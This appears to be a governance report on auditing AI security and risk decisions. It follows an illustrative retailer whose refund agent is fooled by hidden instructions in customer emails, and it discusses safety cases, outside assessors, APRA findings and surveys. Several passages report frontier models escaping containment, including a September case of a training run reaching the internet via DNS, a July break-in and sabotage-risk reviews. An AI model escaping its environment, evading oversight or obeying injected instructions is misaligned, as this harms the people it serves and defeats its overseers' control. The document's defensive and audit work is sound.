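| Public release | Customers and their systems | Training, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

The move from research to staff use deserves more attention than it usually gets. It gives the model access to the company's own code and messages, even though no customer is involved. OpenAI calls this move a major change in risk. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

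### Safety cases

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them.

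A simple safety case might start with the claim that a model in training can't reach the internet. The engineers support it with smaller claims about the isolated environment, the virtual machine and the network boundary, and attach test results to each one. A reviewer looks for weak evidence and for routes to the internet that the argument doesn't cover. In September, DNS was such a route, so the main claim would have been false even if the tests of the other barriers were all accurate.

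A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue with a model. Without one, a risk team may have to show that the model is dangerous before anyone will delay it, which is difficult when the researchers have most of the evidence. But those researchers also write the safety case, so it can leave out a danger they never thought of. A long, well-organised document may also make reviewers less inclined to ask what is missing.

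OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities can emerge in complicated ways with each advance. A safety case for training is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for proving there are none.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

One argument against leaving risk decisions to insiders is that the developer profits from a launch while outsiders bear much of the risk. The developer also writes the limits and decides whether a model has reached them. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported experts' view that OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether it had. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating would have required the company to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.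 OpenAI later called Astra its first Critical model, which means it had not given that rating to the models behind the July break-in.

Developers also admit that the judgement is getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

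Outsiders have a different problem, because they arrive late and see less than insiders do. When the EU published its Code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A regulator that set limits without understanding the models might ban something harmless and miss something dangerous. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the outside reviews it wants.

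Access would help outside assessors, but the companies control it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to work inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable if the delay is short. The EU Code generally limits such delays to 30 business days for the independent evaluators it covers.

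*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* calls for more outside involvement, arguing that safety staff see risks first but need outside experts to work out what to do about them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote it to the company's oversight bodies a week after OpenAI dismissed all three from its safety staff, amid conflicting accounts of the reasons. If they are right, a company that makes its staff afraid to talk to outsiders benefits less from both its staff and outside experts.

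Developers and outsiders should share the work. Estimating how likely a model is to escape its test environment takes inside knowledge, so the developer's staff should draft the estimate and outside evaluators with real access should challenge it. Governments should decide how great a chance of mass harm is tolerable. That decision requires no special knowledge of the company's computers, and governments already make similar ones for aircraft and nuclear plants on behalf of the people who would be hurt.

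Under the EU Code, developers still choose their own limits, but they must send their reasoning to the AI Office, normally unredacted. The Office can object to a limit that is too permissive, if it has enough staff who understand the reasoning.

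## Checking that the division works

A company can divide security and risk work sensibly on paper but fail to follow the plan. Before its 2017 data breach, the US credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but its staff had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to show the danger of auditing governance alone. An auditor has to check both whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice.

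At the retailer, internal audit makes these checks and reports to the board. Board members can ask for the same records themselves.

### Tracing one risk

The auditor picks one threat report and follows it to the decision it led to. The auditor should choose the report, because the teams would naturally offer one they had handled well. Suppose the auditor picks the security firm's report about the new way to hide instructions.

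| Day | What happened | Record the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The report arrives | The original email |
| 1 | An analyst links it to the refund fraud entry | The analyst's log |
| 7 | The weekly count of held payments comes to 23, and the manager lowers the refund limit to $20 | The list of held payments; the payment tool's settings history |
| 9 | The two teams estimate expected fraud at $180,000 a year | The one-page message |
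| 9 | The manager signs a two-week acceptance | The signed record |

Once the count came in, everyone acted on time. But the original acceptance lists "a new kind of attack" as a trigger, so the two-day deadline should have started on day 1, when the analyst logged the report. Lowering the limit on day 3 instead of day 7 would have prevented about $1,700 of fraud. The analysts also added up held payments only once a week, although at 23 a week, the eighth held payment would have arrived on about the third day.

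The auditor can also work backwards from a signed acceptance, checking each figure against the original evidence. This catches numbers that somebody copied from an older document and that nobody can now explain. It's also worth rereading a few reports that the analysts dismissed, because a mistaken dismissal leaves no revised estimate to check.

### Comparing claims with tests

Suppose that, before the new technique appeared, the auditor had hired outside testers to repeat the joint test. According to the register, 10% of attacks get past both controls. The testers send 500 attacks that fool the unprotected agent, and 70 of them, or 14%, get through. Expected fraud is then $21,000 a year, compared with the $15,000 the manager accepted.

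That is still below the board's ceiling of $25,000. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 17%, and at 17% the loss would exceed the ceiling.

Many companies have no claim to compare with a test result. The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners in 2026. Only 25% tracked recall, the share of real threats that an AI security tool catches, while 45% tracked savings of time and money (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). The filter's 80% is a recall figure. A filter that misses more attacks sends fewer emails to clerks, so a company that tracked only staff time might think the filter was improving when it was getting worse.

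### Expired acceptances and missing owners

If the register includes expiry dates, the auditor can easily find expired acceptances by sorting the entries by date, and then asks about each one. At the retailer, the agent is supposed to lose its power to pay refunds when an acceptance lapses, so the auditor also searches the payment tool for refunds the agent paid without approval after that date. Even one such refund means that the cut-off doesn't work.

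A risk acceptance that a manager has renewed four times based on the same old test deserves as much attention as an overdue one.

The person named in the register as a risk's owner may have left the company, or may never have heard of the risk. To check, the auditor can ring the owner and ask how large the risk is, what limit the board has set, and what the owner could do about it that evening. A customer service manager who owns a refund risk but doesn't know how to pause refunds would fail this check.

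The auditor should also compare the register with a list of the AI agents that have accounts on the company's systems. An agent with an account but no entry in the register has probably never had a risk assessment.

### A joint exercise

The retailer's drills measure how long it takes someone to lower the refund limit. A joint exercise covers more, from an attack to a signed decision.

Testers use the new technique in emails to the live agent, sent from customer accounts that the company controls. If they choose emails that already fool the unprotected agent, about 27 should be enough to produce eight held payments. About eight more refunds will go through, to the company's own cards. The analysts on duty don't know that it is an exercise. The customer service manager has agreed not to answer the phone, so the analyst handling the case has to decide whether to use the authority to act after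 30 minutes.

The auditor then watches what the two teams do. They may restrict the agent quickly but fail to agree on an estimate, or produce a good estimate that the manager can't understand.

Many organisations would probably find such an exercise uncomfortable. In 2026 ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* reports that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. A second release, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, adds that 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting AI systems down or overriding them. Some of their organisations may have a good process, but staff who don't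 know about it can't follow it.

### Measures and how people game them

Boards like numbers they can track each quarter, but some popular ones do harm. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that analysts who are measured on how fast they close tickets have a reason to dismiss alerts as false alarms. Counting detection rules encourages people to write many bad ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Chismon argues that the only figures worth reporting outside the team are how long it takes to detect an attack and to respond to it. Companies can measure both with a red team, which attacks them as a real enemy would, or a purple team, in which attackers and defenders work together.

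That is good advice for a security team, but it isn't enough to check how two teams work together. A company can detect an attack in minutes and still take months to tell the person who accepted the risk. The retailer could use six measures.

| Measure | Definition | How people can game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to a revised estimate | Days from a threat report's arrival to the risk team's new figure, or its recorded decision to keep the old one | Log the report late, or write "no change" without looking | Use the time on the original email; recheck some of the "no change" entries |
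| Time to restrict | Time from the first successful attack in an exercise to the lower refund limit | Warn the analysts, or choose an easy attack | Let outside testers choose the date and the attack |
| Claim gap | Percentage points between a control's success rate in the register and its rate in an independent test | Test with old attacks | Ask people who did not build the control to write new ones |
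| Overdue acceptances | Share of acceptances still in use after their expiry date | Renew them in bulk, or set distant dates | Count renewals that have no new evidence behind them |
| Confirmed owners | Share of risks whose named owner agrees that they own it and knows the limit | Name one senior executive for everything | Count the risks per owner |
| Forecast error | Frauds found in a sample of paid refunds, scaled up to all refunds and divided by the forecast | Investigate only the refunds that look honest | Let internal audit draw the sample at random |

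The board should see the slowest case as well as the average, because an average can hide a long delay on a serious case. If the teams take one day to revise each of nine trivial estimates and 60 days to revise a serious one, the average is about seven days.

Targets also need care, because if a board demands every estimate within two days, some will be guesses. A good auditor would also worry about a claim gap of zero every quarter, since attackers keep changing their methods and a properly run test should occasionally find a gap.

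### Designing internal audit for frontier developers

The retailer's auditor can hire testers and read any email. At a frontier AI developer, the evidence may include model weights that thieves would want to steal, and the model may change before the auditor finishes. Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce in London, partly to help developers meet the assurance duty in the EU Code. They identify four choices in setting up an internal audit function.

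| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, the systems around it, the governance, or all of them | Direct evidence of danger against cost and how fast findings go out of date |
| Sourcing | In-house staff, a mix of staff and outside specialists, or an outside firm | Security and inside knowledge against visible independence |
| Frequency | Yearly, every three or six months, when something happens, or continuously | Fresh findings against disruption |
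| Access | Structural, procedural, operational or technical information | Stronger conclusions against the danger of a leak |

A model-level audit checks, for example, whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. It gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. A board also can't learn from it whether someone could steal the weights.

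System-level audits cover monitoring, access controls and incident response. They can show whether staff would notice an attack on the safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. After OpenAI's September incident, for example, a system-level auditor could have asked why a job kept running for two and a half hours after a person began to investigate. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid the longest, but a company could pass one even if its servers were unpatched.

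Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive in-house who can bring in outside specialists. In-house auditors know the company and can keep its secrets inside it, but outsiders may doubt that a developer can audit itself impartially. Former safety researchers might also audit controls they built, unless the company makes them wait first. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs more sensitive data to leave the company, and it may also be selling the company consultancy services. A company can change the arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

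Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a model could miss three releases. But their sample plan allows 100 working days for one audit of hacking-ability tests, so repeating it every quarter would occupy almost two auditors full time, not counting the time researchers spend answering their questions. Updating the audit plan takes much less work than carrying out more audits, so they recommend revising it during the year. They also suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Automated checks can run continuously, but they need to be audited too.

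An auditor's conclusions can go only as far as the evidence they have access to. Organisation charts and policies describe what a company intends. Interviews and incident records give evidence of what people do, and logs and test results give evidence of what the systems do. An auditor who can't see enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" should offer only "limited assurance" and explain why.

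Developers can give outside reviewers partial access. OpenAI gave the research group Apollo Research access to the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, but limited how much it could look at and for how long. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the danger of sabotage by its models, it relied mostly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. This approach protects secrets well, but METR had to trust many of the answers.

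The recommendations come from auditing standards and examples in other industries. Gomez and colleagues did not test any of the arrangements at an AI company, and their ratings of cost and friction are judgements. Their preferred mix of staff and outsiders also makes sense for the retailer, because its audit department is unlikely to need a prompt injection specialist year-round.

### What APRA found in Australia

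Regulators can examine companies that would not publish their own audit findings. In late 2025 APRA, an Australian financial regulator, examined how some large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees (which run pension funds) were using AI. On 30 April 2026 it wrote to every firm it regulates so that smaller firms could learn from the results (APRA, 2026).

It found that companies were moving from internal experiments to uses that affect customers, such as sorting insurance claims and processing loan applications, and that security practice was struggling to keep up. Systems for managing logins and permissions had not adjusted to AI agents. Staff were writing so much software with AI that it strained the checks on new releases, and security testing had gaps. Firms did not consistently patch software fast enough to keep pace with attacks. Some employees used AI tools outside the approved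 rules, and in many cases the firm relied on a written policy, or on catching people afterwards, when it could have blocked the tools.

Boards were keen on the benefits of AI, but many were still learning enough about the technology to challenge management. APRA noted that they relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries and didn't sufficiently examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. A director who has seen only the supplier's slides about the retailer's filter won't know to ask about attachments.

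Some firms also depended heavily on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested a plan for replacing a critical supplier. Contracts often included little about audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents. The retailer could fix part of its problem by adding a contract term that requires its supplier to announce every change to the model.

APRA criticised firms for relying on samples and one-off checks, which suit AI models badly because a model's behaviour can change. Few firms had continuous monitoring that would catch a failing control promptly. Many risk and internal audit teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, and often checked systems after they were in use.

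APRA expects second-line risk teams and internal audit to have the technical skills and tools to assess AI systems, including agents, independently. It wants them to look at security, data, model performance, resilience, privacy and treatment of customers together. This would help with flaws that appear as minor entries in several registers. Firms should assess risks before deployment and throughout a system's life, and monitor each system continuously in proportion to how critical it is. They should also keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, and have a fallback where AI supports critical operations.

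Boards must understand AI well enough to challenge management and to oversee a strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite and has clear triggers. APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. Its later joint paper with ASIC focused much more on acting quickly.

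APRA also criticises firms for treating AI as "just another technology". A firm can avoid this and still follow the Five Eyes agencies' advice to manage AI security within existing frameworks. It can keep one risk register and one approval process but test its AI agents differently from its other software.

The letter uses words such as "many" and "few" instead of counts, and large Australian financial firms aren't typical of other companies. But these firms already have risk teams and auditors supervised by a regulator, so an ordinary retailer probably doesn't do much better.

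### What surveys of practice can tell a board

Surveys provide figures, whereas APRA gives qualitative descriptions. But survey respondents are describing their own organisations, and many of the sponsors sell security products. The SANS survey had 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Wiz (SANS Institute, 2026).

SANS surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 senior security leaders. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme, compared with 36% of the practitioners who answered the same question. Bromiley concludes that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal".

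With only 57 leaders in the sample, the gap is also uncertain and could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 28 percentage points. The leaders were a separate group, so some may work at companies with better programmes. But a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by Heimdal, a security vendor, found a gap in the same direction. In the US, 29% of senior executives said that AI risk was under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%, according to TechRound. An auditor can check for such a gap at one company by asking a director and an analyst, separately, to describe the programme.

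More security teams now have a role in governing AI, but formal programmes are only slightly more common. In the SANS survey, 76% of security teams had such a role, up from 68% a year earlier, while the share of practitioners reporting a formal programme rose from 35% to 36%. One respondent described the job as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 113 security chiefs, conducted by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search in April and May 2026. Chiefs with mature AI security programmes rated the risk AI posed to them at the time at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with the least mature programmes rated it at 7.8. The headline goes further than the data, because the survey compared different chiefs' ratings at one time and doesn't show that risk falls as a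 programme gets stronger.

The same person supplied both scores, and a security chief who believes in the programme will feel safer. The survey also compared different companies at one time rather than tracking the same companies as they improved. A firm that uses AI only to summarise meetings has less to worry about and can probably organise its security more easily, so the programme may not be the reason its risk is low. Many of the ratings may not be based on any testing, since 71% of organisations had not tested their AI systems at all, according to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*.

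The retailer's security chief could sincerely have rated refund fraud as a 2 when the new technique arrived, given a mature programme, a tested filter and an estimate of $15,000. The true figure was closer to $180,000. To show that a programme reduces risk, researchers would need to measure losses or the success of test attacks at the same companies before and after they adopt it, and preferably also at similar companies that change nothing.

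### Who owns AI security

Surveys give different answers about who is in charge, mostly because they cover different jobs. Security teams lead on protecting AI in 53% of organisations, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). The survey polled 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025, and Google paid for it and helped write the questions. The chief information officer or head of IT decides on buying and adopting AI in 42% of organisations, according to Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026).

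ISACA, which had the largest sample, asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or serious error. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the security chief (13%). One in five respondents did not know.

These answers suggest that security teams often protect a system that someone else chose, while a third person, or nobody in particular, is accountable for any harm it causes. That can work if everyone knows who does what, but it often doesn't seem to. According to HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, 73% of organisations reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls.

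Schellman, an audit firm, worries about companies where one executive both approves an AI tool and is accountable for it, because that person has a reason to see their own decision as low-risk. The retailer's customer service manager is in a similar position, but has to use the risk team's estimate and stay within the board's ceiling.

There is no good evidence yet that any one owner is best. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) compares chief AI officers, wider roles for existing executives, governance councils and ownership by business units, and finds little sign that any of them consistently does better. BSI, which sells training and certification in AI management, still recommends putting a named person in control. Finding out who that person is would be an easy first audit test for the fifth of ISACA's respondents who didn't know.
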